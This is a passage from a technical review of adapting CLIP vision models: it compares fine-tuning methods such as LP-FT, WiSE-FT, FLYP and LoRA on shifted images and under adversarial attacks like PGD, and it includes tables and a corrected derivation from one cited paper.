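| 1 | 74.9 | 61.0 | 73.3 | 60.6 |
| 2 | 75.1 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 74.3 | 61.2 | 73.6 | 61.3 |
| 7 | 73.2 | 61.4 | 74.4 | 59.3 |
| 12 (all) | 72.8 | 61.3 | 74.3 | 58.2 |

They conclude that partial fine-tuning beats full fine-tuning on both kinds of image. Under cross-entropy, their figures support this for ImageNet, but accuracy on shifted images is practically the same whenever two or more blocks are trained. Under the contrastive loss, training all the blocks lowers accuracy on shifted images by about three points and slightly raises it on ImageNet.

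The paper's own method, SRAPF, scores higher, at 76.4% on ImageNet and 64.4% on the shifted sets. It first fine-tunes the last four blocks on the labelled images plus 471,876 images retrieved from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. It then trains on only the labelled images, with small perturbations. The comparison is uneven because the retrieved images outnumber the 16,000 labelled ones by about 30 to 1.

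### Feature distortion

Full fine-tuning did well on shifted images in that study, but earlier work had found the opposite. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten shifted datasets in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Their ImageNet runs used CLIP ViT-B/16, and the others used a ResNet-50 with various kinds of pretraining.

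| Method | Ordinary images, all datasets (%) | Shifted images, all datasets (%) | ImageNet, CLIP (%) | Four shifted ImageNet sets, CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 81.7 | about 48 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | about 58 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 81.7 | about 61 |

(The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.)

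Their explanation starts with the head, which usually has random values at first. The gradient reaches the encoder through the head, so while the head is still wrong, training also changes the encoder to make up for it. Kumar and colleagues analysed this in a two-layer linear model that outputs $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ plays the part of the encoder and $v$ the head. For one training input $x$ with correct output $y$, the gradient of the squared error is:

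$$\nabla_B L = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\;v\,x^\top$$

Because of the factor $x^\top$, training changes $B$ only along the directions of the training inputs, so an input orthogonal to all of them keeps its old features. But the head adjusts to the new features of the training inputs and no longer fits the old ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

For example, suppose each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is $3x_1+3x_2$. The pretrained feature is $x_1+x_2$, so the correct head is 3. Suppose also that $x_2=0$ in all the training data. A linear probe learns a head of 3 and is right on every input. Fine-tuning in very small steps from a head of 0 gives a head of about 1.59 and a feature of about $1.88x_1+x_2$. The output is correct on the training data, because 1.59 × 1.88 is about 3. But an input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ gets an output of about 1.59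 instead of 3.

In the theory, distortion depends on how far the random head starts from a good solution, because the encoder changes while the head is getting there. Large steps aren't necessary for this, since the proof covers infinitesimally small learning rates. Large early gradients from the head, which are commonly blamed, may still make the distortion worse in practice.

The remedy, LP-FT, is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole model starting from that head. In the example above, the probe leaves no error, so fine-tuning does not change the feature. On real data, LP-FT matched or beat both alternatives on all ten shifted datasets. Hua and colleagues later applied this idea to adversarial training, using a head trained on attacked images.

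Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved a ResNet-50's features on a dataset of animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for ordinary images and 0.0167 for shifted ones, a modest difference in the direction the theory predicts. LP-FT moved the features only 0.0011 and 0.0009, which is stronger evidence for the theory.

### Averaging the weights

A bad initial head can't fully explain why fine-tuning lowers accuracy on shifted images. CLIP doesn't need a random head, because its text vectors already provide a good one, and Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started from that head in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. With CLIP ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels, their full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered the average over five shifted sets from 73.4% to 68.6%.

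Their method, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The averaged model with $\alpha=0.5$ scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, better than either of the models it averages. It needs no extra training and runs as fast as a single model.

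Surprisingly, accuracy stays high along the straight line between the weights of the original model and those of the model fine-tuned from it. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starting points typically gives a model no better than random guessing. Wortsman and colleagues leave open exactly why averaging works here. It is easier to understand when only the head is trained, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. They found that the zero-shot head was more confident on shifted images and the learned head more confident on ImageNet, so the average tends to follow whichever head is more reliable for the image.

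### Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss

In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed continuing CLIP's original training instead. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a small dog" and trains both encoders with the contrastive loss. FLYP is the contrastive method in Wang and colleagues' comparison. On CLIP ViT-B/16, FLYP beat full fine-tuning by 4.2 points on average over seven shifted datasets and LP-FT by more than one point.

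FLYP's gain didn't seem to come just from training the text encoder, because training both encoders with cross-entropy and the same prompts gave lower accuracy. When a batch contains two images of dogs, FLYP's loss treats each one's caption as wrong for the other. Goyal and colleagues tried to correct this, but accuracy fell. They don't have a full explanation for either result.

### What later comparisons found

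Later results don't support FLYP as the default choice. Wang and colleagues found that, with 16 images per class, it had almost the lowest accuracy on shifted data of the methods they tested. *TRACER*, *The Geometry of Robustness* and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (all 2026) give figures for CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on the whole ImageNet training set. These papers average over different datasets, so the table gives recalculated averages for the four shifted sets that Wang and colleagues used.

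| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of four shifted sets (%) | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | *TRACER* |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.5 | *The Geometry of Robustness* |
| LP-FT | 82.4 | 61.3 | *TRACER* |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 60.6 | *TRACER* |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 61.9 | *The Geometry of Robustness* |
| WiSE-FT, original figures | 81.7 | 64.4 | *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* |
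| CaRot | 83.2 | 64.0 | *TRACER* |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 | *TRACER* |

CaRot combines FLYP's loss with an objective that trains the model to match the predictions of a running average of its own weights. CaRot and TRACER both clearly beat LP-FT and FLYP on shifted images, although TRACER's figures come from the paper that introduced it. WiSE-FT still does well for a method from 2021.

The two WiSE-FT rows differ by about 2.5 points on shifted images, which is more than the gap between several of the methods. Small training choices can have effects this large. In one test by Wortsman and colleagues, changing the learning rate from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ changed accuracy by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted images. A user who tunes only on ordinary images could therefore easily miss a large loss of accuracy on shifted ones. For the same reason,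 a gap of one or two points between papers isn't good evidence that one method is better.

### The number of images and the type of task

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on shifted images by about four points with 16 training images per class, but lowered it by about five with all of ImageNet. The difference is probably due in part to the number of images, but it's hard to say how much, because the training recipes also differed and Wang and colleagues used a very low learning rate for the encoder.

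Their runs with fewer images hold the recipe more or less constant. The table shows accuracy with 4 and with 16 images per class.

| Method | ImageNet, 4 → 16 images (%) | Shifted sets, 4 → 16 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 70.3 → 71.7 | 59.7 → 59.2 |
| Linear probe | 71.4 → 73.7 | 59.6 → 60.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 70.9 → 72.8 | 60.7 → 61.3 |
| Last four blocks | 71.6 → 74.3 | 61.0 → 61.2 |
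| FLYP | 71.8 → 74.3 | 59.2 → 58.2 |

With four images per class, the linear probe nearly matches the best of these methods on ImageNet. CoOp gains the least from more images, which is consistent with its small number of parameters. For CoOp and FLYP, extra ImageNet images reduce accuracy on the shifted sets.

The best method also depends on the quality of the pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues' argument for leaving the encoder unchanged assumes that its features are good and that the test images are very different from the training images. When they used a weaker pretrained ResNet-50, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on shifted images by 71% to 66%. It also beat linear probing by 92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, a near-copy of CIFAR-10. Changing CLIP's encoder should therefore help most on tasks that its training data covered poorly.

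Loedeman and colleagues provide some support for this. They adapted CLIP ViT-B/32 to 12 datasets, using all the training data for each. Full fine-tuning averaged 86.9% accuracy, about three points above a linear head, and a learned pixel pattern averaged 78.2%. Their Prompt Generation Network, which uses image-specific tokens, also averaged 86.9%. Full fine-tuning did better than the network on house numbers (SVHN), 95.7% to 94.2%, but worse on scene photographs (SUN397), 64.0% to 70.9%. SVHN has 73,300 training images for 10 classes and SUN397 has 15,900 for 397, so the amount of data could explain the difference as much as the type of image.

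FLYP's results also depend on the task. Goyal and colleagues found that, with few labelled images, it beat the other methods by 3.8 points at detecting tumour tissue and by 4.4 points at judging the sentiment of text shown as an image. Both tasks differ greatly from ordinary photo classification, and neither result conflicts with FLYP's poor accuracy on shifted ImageNet data.

### None of these tests has an attacker

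The rankings above cover only accuracy on clean and shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues explicitly excluded adversarial examples and studied natural shifts, which they consider more representative when there is no active adversary. Ranking the methods by adversarial robustness therefore requires separate evidence.

Wang and colleagues' SRAPF includes "adversarial" fine-tuning, which perturbs the image vectors that come out of the encoder rather than the pixels that go in. Added on its own to partial fine-tuning, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.3% to 74.9% and accuracy on shifted data from 61.2% to 61.8%. They didn't test the resulting models under attack.

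An advantage on ordinary and shifted images can disappear in adversarial training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a later paper that borrows FLYP's title, used FLYP's loss to train CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet images. This improved neither robust nor clean accuracy over earlier adversarial fine-tuning methods. Contrastive training did improve robustness when it used attacked web images with their real captions instead of ImageNet images with captions made from labels.

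## Does adaptation without any defence make CLIP easier to attack?

Adapting CLIP on clean images seems to make little difference to how easily an attacker can fool it, mainly because the original model has almost no robustness to lose. In the more careful of two published comparisons, fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder changed average robust accuracy under perturbations of 1/255 by less than one percentage point, and the direction of the change depended on the attack. Other experiments found larger differences. A vision model other than CLIP lost more than half of its robust accuracy late in fine-tuning. A linear probe on CLIP was also less robust than the original text vectors, though only under an attack that didn't use the class vectors.

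### What a new head can change

Linear probes and text prompts are the simplest case, because they change only the class vectors. Let $z$ be the image vector scaled to length 1, $w_y$ the vector of the correct class and $w_j$ the vector of a competing class. The score gap between the two classes is:

$$m_j(z) = (w_y - w_j)\cdot z$$

A linear probe also adds the difference between two biases, which is the same for every image. The attacker succeeds when the gap for any competing class falls below zero. For this to happen, $z$ has to move a distance equal to the gap divided by the length of $w_y-w_j$.

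For example, suppose the text vectors for "dog" and "cat" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. The difference between them has length $\sqrt{2-2\times0.8}\approx0.632$. If a picture of a dog has a gap of 0.06, CLIP would give "dog" a probability of 99.8% against "cat", but moving $z$ by 0.06/0.632, or about 0.095, in the right direction would close the gap.

The direction of a movement matters much more than its length. In a space of 512 dimensions, a step of length 0.095 in a random direction typically moves $z$ only about 0.004 towards the boundary. The test-time defence of Xing and colleagues adds random noise of up to 4/255 to an image and does nothing more if the noise shifts the image vector by at least 20% of its length. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the defence gave the same accuracy as noise alone, which implies that almost every vector shifted at least that far. That is at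 least twice as far as the attack in the example needs to move a vector, yet accuracy fell by only about four points because the noise mostly didn't move the vectors towards a wrong class.

Scaling the head doesn't change how far $z$ has to move to change the label. If training multiplies every class vector by ten, the gap in the example grows to 0.6, but the length of $w_y-w_j$ grows to 6.32, so $z$ still has to move 0.095. The model's labels stay the same, but its probabilities become more extreme. This can make the model look more robust than it is, because PGD can fail on very confident models.

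A new head can also change the direction of $w_y-w_j$, which moves the boundary. Whether this helps depends on how far an attacker can push $z$ in the new direction. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $z$ with respect to the pixel values. To a first approximation, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can reduce the gap by:

$$\varepsilon\,\big\|J^\top (w_y-w_j)\big\|_1$$

Training a linear probe changes $w_y-w_j$ but not $J$, which depends on the encoder. The probe could in principle become more robust by relying on feature directions that change little when the pixels change, but ordinary training doesn't reward this.

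Suppose one entry of the image vector differs by 0.20 between dogs and cats, and an attacker can shift it by 0.50. Another entry differs by 0.10, but the attacker can shift it by only 0.04. If a classifier uses the second entry and its boundary is halfway between the classes, the attack fails because 0.04 is less than the 0.05 distance to the boundary. With the first entry, the attack succeeds because that distance is 0.10 and the attacker can shift the entry by 0.50. But if both entries are equally noisy on clean images, ordinary training gives more weight to the first because it separates the classes more widely.

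The frozen encoder also limits how robust any head can be. If an attacker can perturb a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat, each within the budget, so that both produce the same image vector, the head has to give that vector a single label, which will be wrong for one of them. This limit applies to linear probes, CoOp and any other classifier that uses only the output of the frozen encoder. It also applies to CoCoOp, because its class vectors depend on the image only through $f(x)$. Such shared vectors are probably common, since PGD at 4/255 can make zero-shot CLIP misclassify nearly every image, although that result alone doesn't prove it.

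Methods that change the encoder, such as LoRA and full fine-tuning, can change $J$, so this limit doesn't apply to them. They could make the encoder more or less sensitive, and the clean training loss doesn't directly control which.

### Features that predict well but break easily

One hypothesis is that clean training makes a model more vulnerable because networks rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a small change to the image can reverse. Li and colleagues take this idea from earlier work by Tsipras, Ilyas and their co-authors and extend it to fine-tuning. They suggest that pretrained features are fairly robust to attacks on a new task, and that fine-tuning then adds non-robust features from the new dataset, which raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

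A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let each of $d$ features equal $\eta y$ plus noise with standard deviation 1. The classifier averages the features and predicts the sign of the average.

With 10,000 features and $\eta=0.0233$, each feature alone predicts the label correctly only 50.9% of the time. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, which puts the mean of the average 2.33 standard deviations on the correct side of zero and makes the classifier 99% accurate. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.05 towards the wrong label, which is a twentieth of the noise in a single feature, the mean of the average moves from 0.0233 to −0.0267 and accuracy falls to 0.4%.

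A classifier with 100 stronger features, each with $\eta=0.233$, also reaches 99% on clean data, but the same attack lowers its accuracy only to 96.6%. So two models with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly under attack, depending on whether they rely on many weak features or fewer, stronger ones. Only experiments can show whether fine-tuning pushes an image encoder towards weak features.

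### Robust accuracy rises and then falls

Li and colleagues tested this by attacking models repeatedly during fine-tuning. They used a Vision Transformer (ViT-Base) pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled images in 21,843 classes. Unlike CLIP, this model learned from class labels rather than captions and has no text encoder, so the results show what can happen in a similar network but not whether it happens in CLIP.

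The study covers 231 fine-tuned models and seven methods: full fine-tuning, linear probing, BitFit, LoRA, adapters, Compacter and IA3. Compacter is a type of adapter that saves parameters by building its matrices from smaller ones. IA3 learns factors that rescale activations inside each layer. The attack was 15 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 1/255 and a step size of 0.25/255. Li and colleagues attacked the model every 50 steps for the first 700 training steps, and less often after that. They made about 2,100 measurements of robust accuracy on five datasets.

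On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects in 256 classes, accuracy changed in a similar way during training with BitFit, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell steadily to about 10% by the end of training. It fell slightly more gradually with LoRA and adapters than with full fine-tuning and BitFit.

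Much of the early rise in robust accuracy may just be the head learning the task. The newly added parameters start at random values, so the model can't initially tell the 256 classes apart, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. A user who fine-tunes CLIP with its text vectors as the head starts with a working classifier and may not see this rise.

The later fall is more interesting because the model's performance on clean images was improving or holding steady at the time. This fits the hypothesis about non-robust features, but Li and colleagues didn't measure those features, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell which features a model learns from which dataset, and when. They suggest also tracking attacks on images from the original pretraining data, which might help to separate features learned in pretraining from those learned during adaptation.

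The size of the fall depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), robust accuracy dropped sharply as clean accuracy gained its last ten points. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to task difficulty. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 all appear in the pretraining data, whereas telling bird species apart may force the model to use finer and more fragile details. They also tried Places365, which has about 1.8 million photographs of scenes, but the models reached only about 50% clean and 5% robust accuracy, too low to show a trend.

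### Which methods kept the best balance

To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted every checkpoint of a training run by its clean and robust accuracy. They kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures, joined them into a curve called the Pareto frontier, and calculated the area under it. A larger area means the run offered better combinations of clean and robust accuracy. The last column of the table gives averages calculated from their figures.

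| Dataset | BitFit | Compacter | LoRA | Adapters | IA3 | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| CUB-200 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
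| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

BitFit has the largest area on the two CIFAR datasets, 81.5% above average on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100. Compacter has the largest on the other three, including Caltech-256 (24% above average) and Stanford Dogs (57.5%). These percentages come from the paper's table, because its text swaps some of them. Li and colleagues conclude that changing only the biases suits simple tasks and changing the attention layers suits complex ones. Changing the whole model, or only the head, gives a worse balance.

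The table supports only part of this. Linear probing and full fine-tuning are below average on all five datasets. But BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on all three of the harder datasets, so there is little evidence that it suits only simple tasks. The explanation based on attention layers is weaker still. Li and colleagues inserted adapters and Compacter at the same places in the network and shortened the vectors by the same factor, so the place of the change can't account for the gap between them on Caltech-256, where Compacter has an area of 0.34 and adapters have 0.21, the lowest of all seven methods. The table also has no error bars, so it's unclear how much a second training run would change the order.

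More importantly, the area reflects the whole training run, but a user normally keeps only the final model. Suppose methods A and B both pass through a checkpoint with 85% clean accuracy and finish at 92%. Robust accuracy falls from 30% to 8% for A and from 15% to 12% for B. The area is roughly 0.26 for A and 0.14 for B, even though B's final model is more robust.

Something like this may explain BitFit's large areas, since Li and colleagues report that its robust accuracy tends to peak higher but then fall faster. In a separate test of final models, they varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 20 and the reduction factor of adapters from 4 to 32. Robust accuracy was low throughout, differed little and didn't consistently rise or fall with the number of trainable parameters.

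A user could try to keep the peak robustness by stopping training early. They would have to attack the model regularly during training to find the peak, and accept lower clean accuracy on the harder datasets. Even then, the model would misclassify about three quarters of the attacked Caltech-256 images at the smallest commonly used perturbation budget.

### An error in the theory about full fine-tuning

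Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect more vulnerability when a method updates more weights. Their model uses weak features like those in the calculation above, plus one strong feature that the classifier ignores. The frozen classifier gives each of the $d$ weak features a weight of $1/d$. Fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to the weights of $k$ of those features. For an example with label +1, the score is:

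$$s = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_i$$

They calculate that $s$ has mean $\frac{d+k}{d}\eta$ and variance $\frac{d+k}{d^2}$. For 99% accuracy, the mean has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero, which gives:

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{d+k}}$$

Full fine-tuning corresponds to $k=d$ and lowers the bound from $2.33/\sqrt{d}$ to $2.33/\sqrt{2d}$. Li and colleagues infer that a fully fine-tuned model can reach high accuracy with weaker features and is therefore more vulnerable.

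The mean is correct, but the variance appears to be wrong, and the equation is the same in the published conference paper. Adding the variances of the two sums is valid only if the sums are independent, and here the second sum contains features that are already in the first. Each of those $k$ features has a total weight of $2/d$ and contributes $4/d^2$ to the variance. The other $d-k$ features contribute $1/d^2$ each. The correct variance and bound are:

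$$\operatorname{Var}(s)=\frac{4k+(d-k)}{d^2}=\frac{d+3k}{d^2}, \qquad \eta \ge \frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

With $k=d$, the bound is $2.33/\sqrt{d}$, the same as before fine-tuning. It doesn't change because updating all the weights in this model doubles each one, which leaves the sign of the score unchanged. The classifier therefore makes the same decisions as before, with or without an attacker. For 100 features, the published formula lowers the required $\eta$ from 0.233 to 0.165, while the corrected one leaves it at 0.233.

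Between the two extremes, the corrected bound is slightly higher than before fine-tuning, with a maximum increase of 6% when the method updates a third of the weights. By the paper's own reasoning, partial updates would then make the classifier marginally less vulnerable, so the theoretical model doesn't support the claim that updating more weights makes a classifier easier to attack. The paper's other conclusion still holds: a classifier with more weak features can work with a smaller contribution from each, so small shifts can do more damage. The error doesn't affect the experiments.

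### Shifted images gave a different ranking

In the same study, Li and colleagues also tested models on shifted images with no attacker. They fine-tuned the models on one part of DomainNet, which contains clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and tested them on the other parts. Accuracy on the shifted images rose along with clean accuracy, levelled off below it and then declined only slightly, whereas accuracy under attack fell sharply.

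The ranking of the methods differed too. Full fine-tuning had the highest peak accuracy on shifted data, 73% ± 2%, and linear probing had the lowest, 61% ± 5%. The other five methods were close to each other. A user who chose a method by this test would pick full fine-tuning, even though its area under the accuracy-robustness frontier was below average on every dataset. Kumar and colleagues had earlier found that linear probing beat full fine-tuning on shifted images, so the ranking on shifted data isn't universal either.

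### A linear probe on CLIP

*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compares a linear probe on CLIP, trained on clean images, with CLIP's zero-shot classification. The paper is mainly about AdvPT, a defence that learns text prompts from attacked images, and it includes the probe to check whether extra training data alone would give the same benefit. The table shows averages calculated from the paper's figures over seven datasets of flowers, pets, food, scenes, textures, satellite images and human actions.

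| Image encoder | Head | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Hand-written prompts | 66.9 | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear probe | 86.9 | 7.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | Hand-written prompts | 73.8 | 30.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Linear probe | 89.7 | 12.4 |

The probe raised clean accuracy by 16 to 20 points but cut robust accuracy by almost half with ViT-B/16 and by more than half with ViT-L/14. This may be weaker evidence than it appears that a linear probe makes CLIP easier to attack, because the attack was unusual. Its budget of 16/255 is four times the largest in most work on CLIP, yet zero-shot CLIP had a robust accuracy of 14.6% with one encoder and 30.1% with the other, when almost zero would be expected.

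This is because this version of PGD pushes the altered image's vector away from the original image's vector without using the correct label or the class vectors. Some vectors therefore move far but stay on the correct side of the boundary. When Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack to target the match between image and text, undefended zero-shot CLIP scored 0.0%.

The comparison isolates the effect of the head, because the attack on the encoder is the same whichever head is used. When an attacker moves the image vector without regard to the classes, the text vectors classify the image correctly more often than the learned ones. This may be because the probe gained its extra clean accuracy from fine distinctions in the image vector, which a large shift easily overwhelms. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

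An attacker with access to the class vectors has no reason to use the weaker attack. Zero-shot CLIP already has no robust accuracy against a properly targeted attack, so the probe cannot lower it. The result may matter more when the attacker knows the public CLIP encoder but not the head that a user has trained on it.

There is less evidence on text prompts trained without a defence. Zhang and colleagues compared CoOp, trained on clean images, with AdvPT and found CoOp much less robust but slightly more accurate on clean images. This comparison shows the benefit of training on attacked images, but not whether CoOp is easier to attack than an ordinary hand-written prompt.

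Like a head, CoOp can only move the boundaries between the image vectors, and its training loss on clean images doesn't reward boundaries that are hard to cross under attack. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 is therefore probably near zero, as with hand-written prompts, if the attacker targets CoOp's own class vectors.

### CLIP fine-tuned on clean images

Two papers on defences for CLIP include a baseline with an image encoder fine-tuned on clean images. Both used TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and kept the text vectors as the head so that the model could still classify images from other datasets.

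The earlier baseline comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the defence PMG-AFT in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. They trained every weight of CLIP ViT-B/32's image encoder and averaged the results over TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets, whereas Xing and colleagues averaged over 16 datasets that don't include TinyImageNet. All PGD and CW attacks in the table used ten steps.

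| Study | Attack | Original CLIP (%) | Fine-tuned on clean images (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | PGD, 1/255 | 17.38 | 13.79 | −3.59 |
| Xing and colleagues | PGD, 1/255 | 2.70 | 2.91 | +0.21 |
| Xing and colleagues | CW, 1/255 | 3.54 | 2.86 | −0.68 |
| Xing and colleagues | PGD, 4/255 | 0.09 | 0.96 | +0.87 |

The loss of 3.59 points in the first row is the largest difference but the least reliable. Unmodified CLIP scored 17.38% in that test and 2.70% under nominally the same attack in Xing and colleagues' test. The choice of datasets can't explain much of this gap, because the results also differ on individual datasets. On CIFAR-10, unmodified CLIP scored 42.18% in the first study and 0.74% in the second.

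Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that their PGD attack was weak. When they switched to AutoAttack at the same budget, the original CLIP's average accuracy fell from 17.38% to 1.74%. On PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, it fell from 51.61% to 0.16%. They didn't report AutoAttack results for the model fine-tuned on clean images, so it isn't clear whether any of the 3.59-point gap would remain.

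The gap also varied by dataset. Fine-tuning lowered robust accuracy on 11 of the 16 datasets, raised it on four and left it unchanged on one. The two largest drops were on STL-10, from 67.77% to 47.65%, and on CIFAR-10, from 42.18% to 24.21%. On both datasets, Xing and colleagues' attack left the original CLIP with robust accuracy far below these starting figures, so the original model probably never had much of the robustness that fine-tuning appeared to remove.

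In Xing and colleagues' results at 1/255, fine-tuning slightly raised robust accuracy under PGD and slightly lowered it under CW. Both changes are too small to matter to a user. Clean accuracy on the same datasets changed much more, falling from 61.51% to 55.80%, because the encoder had adapted to TinyImageNet.

Most of these figures measure attacks on tasks that the model wasn't fine-tuned for. The results on TinyImageNet itself are closer to what a user would experience after adapting CLIP to a task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.39% robust accuracy both before and after fine-tuning. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 57.64% to 77.06%, robust accuracy under PGD from 0.19% to 2.19%, and robust accuracy under CW from 0.36% to 1.06%. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so random guessing would score about 0.5%.

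So CLIP gained almost 20 points of clean accuracy without losing any measurable robust accuracy. This doesn't contradict the trade-off that Li and colleagues found, because robust accuracy that starts near zero has almost no room to fall. CW lowers the fine-tuned model's accuracy by about 76 points, compared with 57 for the original, but this is because the fine-tuned model starts higher and both have about the same accuracy after the attack.

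Even the final figures for the other Vision Transformer are similar to CLIP's. On Caltech-256 at 1/255, Li and colleagues' models finished at about 10% robust accuracy. Xing and colleagues measured 8.47% for the original CLIP and 6.76% for the version fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. The attacks and training data differ, so a gap of a few points between the studies doesn't mean much. None of the CLIP results include checkpoints from the middle of training, so we can't tell whether CLIP's robust accuracy also peaks during training and then falls.

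Xing and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning on clean TinyImageNet images, CLIP's image vectors moved somewhat less when they added random noise to the pixels. But attackers don't change pixels at random, and fine-tuning brought no clear improvement under attack.

### Does any difference survive at 4/255?

At 4/255, Xing and colleagues' fine-tuned model has an average robust accuracy of 0.96%, compared with 0.09% for the original. The difference is fewer than nine extra correct answers per thousand images, although it is a roughly tenfold increase.

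Some of that improvement is certainly an artefact of the attack. Any change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so a model's true robust accuracy at 4/255 can't be higher than its measured accuracy under any attack at 1/255. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned model scored 0.94% under CW at 1/255 but 2.75% under PGD at 4/255, so PGD must have missed adversarial examples well within its budget. The same inconsistency appears on CIFAR-100 and OxfordPets. On TinyImageNet, the paper gives 2.19% for PGD at both budgets. This may be a copying error, and it is in any case above the 1.06% under CW at 1/255.

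A budget below 1/255 might separate the original and fine-tuned models more clearly, but ordinary image files can't store a change smaller than one brightness level. At 1/255, the final CLIP models differ by less than one point in the better comparison and by 3.6 points in the comparison with the weaker attack. At 4/255, the measured gap is 0.87 points, which a stronger attack could well remove.

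## Which methods gain from training on attacked images, and does the starting model matter?

Adversarial training makes most adaptation methods more robust, but the gain depends heavily on the starting encoder. In experiments by Hua and colleagues in 2023, a linear probe on ordinary CLIP gained nothing. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gained a lot on CIFAR-10, but almost every CLIP model failed on the harder Caltech-256. All six methods worked when they started from an already robust encoder, and the linear probe did best on Caltech-256. Work from 2025 suggests that the training procedure partly caused the failures on CLIP, because full fine-tuning succeeds if the attack grows stronger gradually.

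### Six methods and three starting models

Hua and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA, bias-only training (BitFit), VPT-Deep and linear probing. They gave every model a new, randomly initialized head, so they did not use CLIP's text encoder. They attacked the training images with seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, twice the largest budget in most work on CLIP, and tested with ten steps at the same budget.

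The experiments used three versions of ViT-B/16. The first had standard training on labelled ImageNet images, and the second is a CLIP model trained on captioned web images from LAION-2B. The third is a public model that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The first model is the proper control for the third, because CLIP also differs from the third in pretraining data and objective.

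The table gives clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Ordinary ImageNet (%) | CLIP (%) | Robust ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.91 / 50.45 | 78.53 / 45.26 | 89.32 / 51.62 |
| LoRA | 82.42 / 47.68 | 69.43 / 41.01 | 90.03 / 56.28 |
| Biases only | 56.30 / 31.19 | 55.85 / 32.06 | 88.29 / 52.94 |
| Adapters | 64.19 / 29.13 | 58.70 / 28.51 | 88.17 / 52.63 |
| VPT-Deep | 68.61 / 31.40 | 40.43 / 24.87 | 88.64 / 54.25 |
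| Linear probe | 52.99 / 0.21 | 74.88 / 0.00 | 84.42 / 35.81 |

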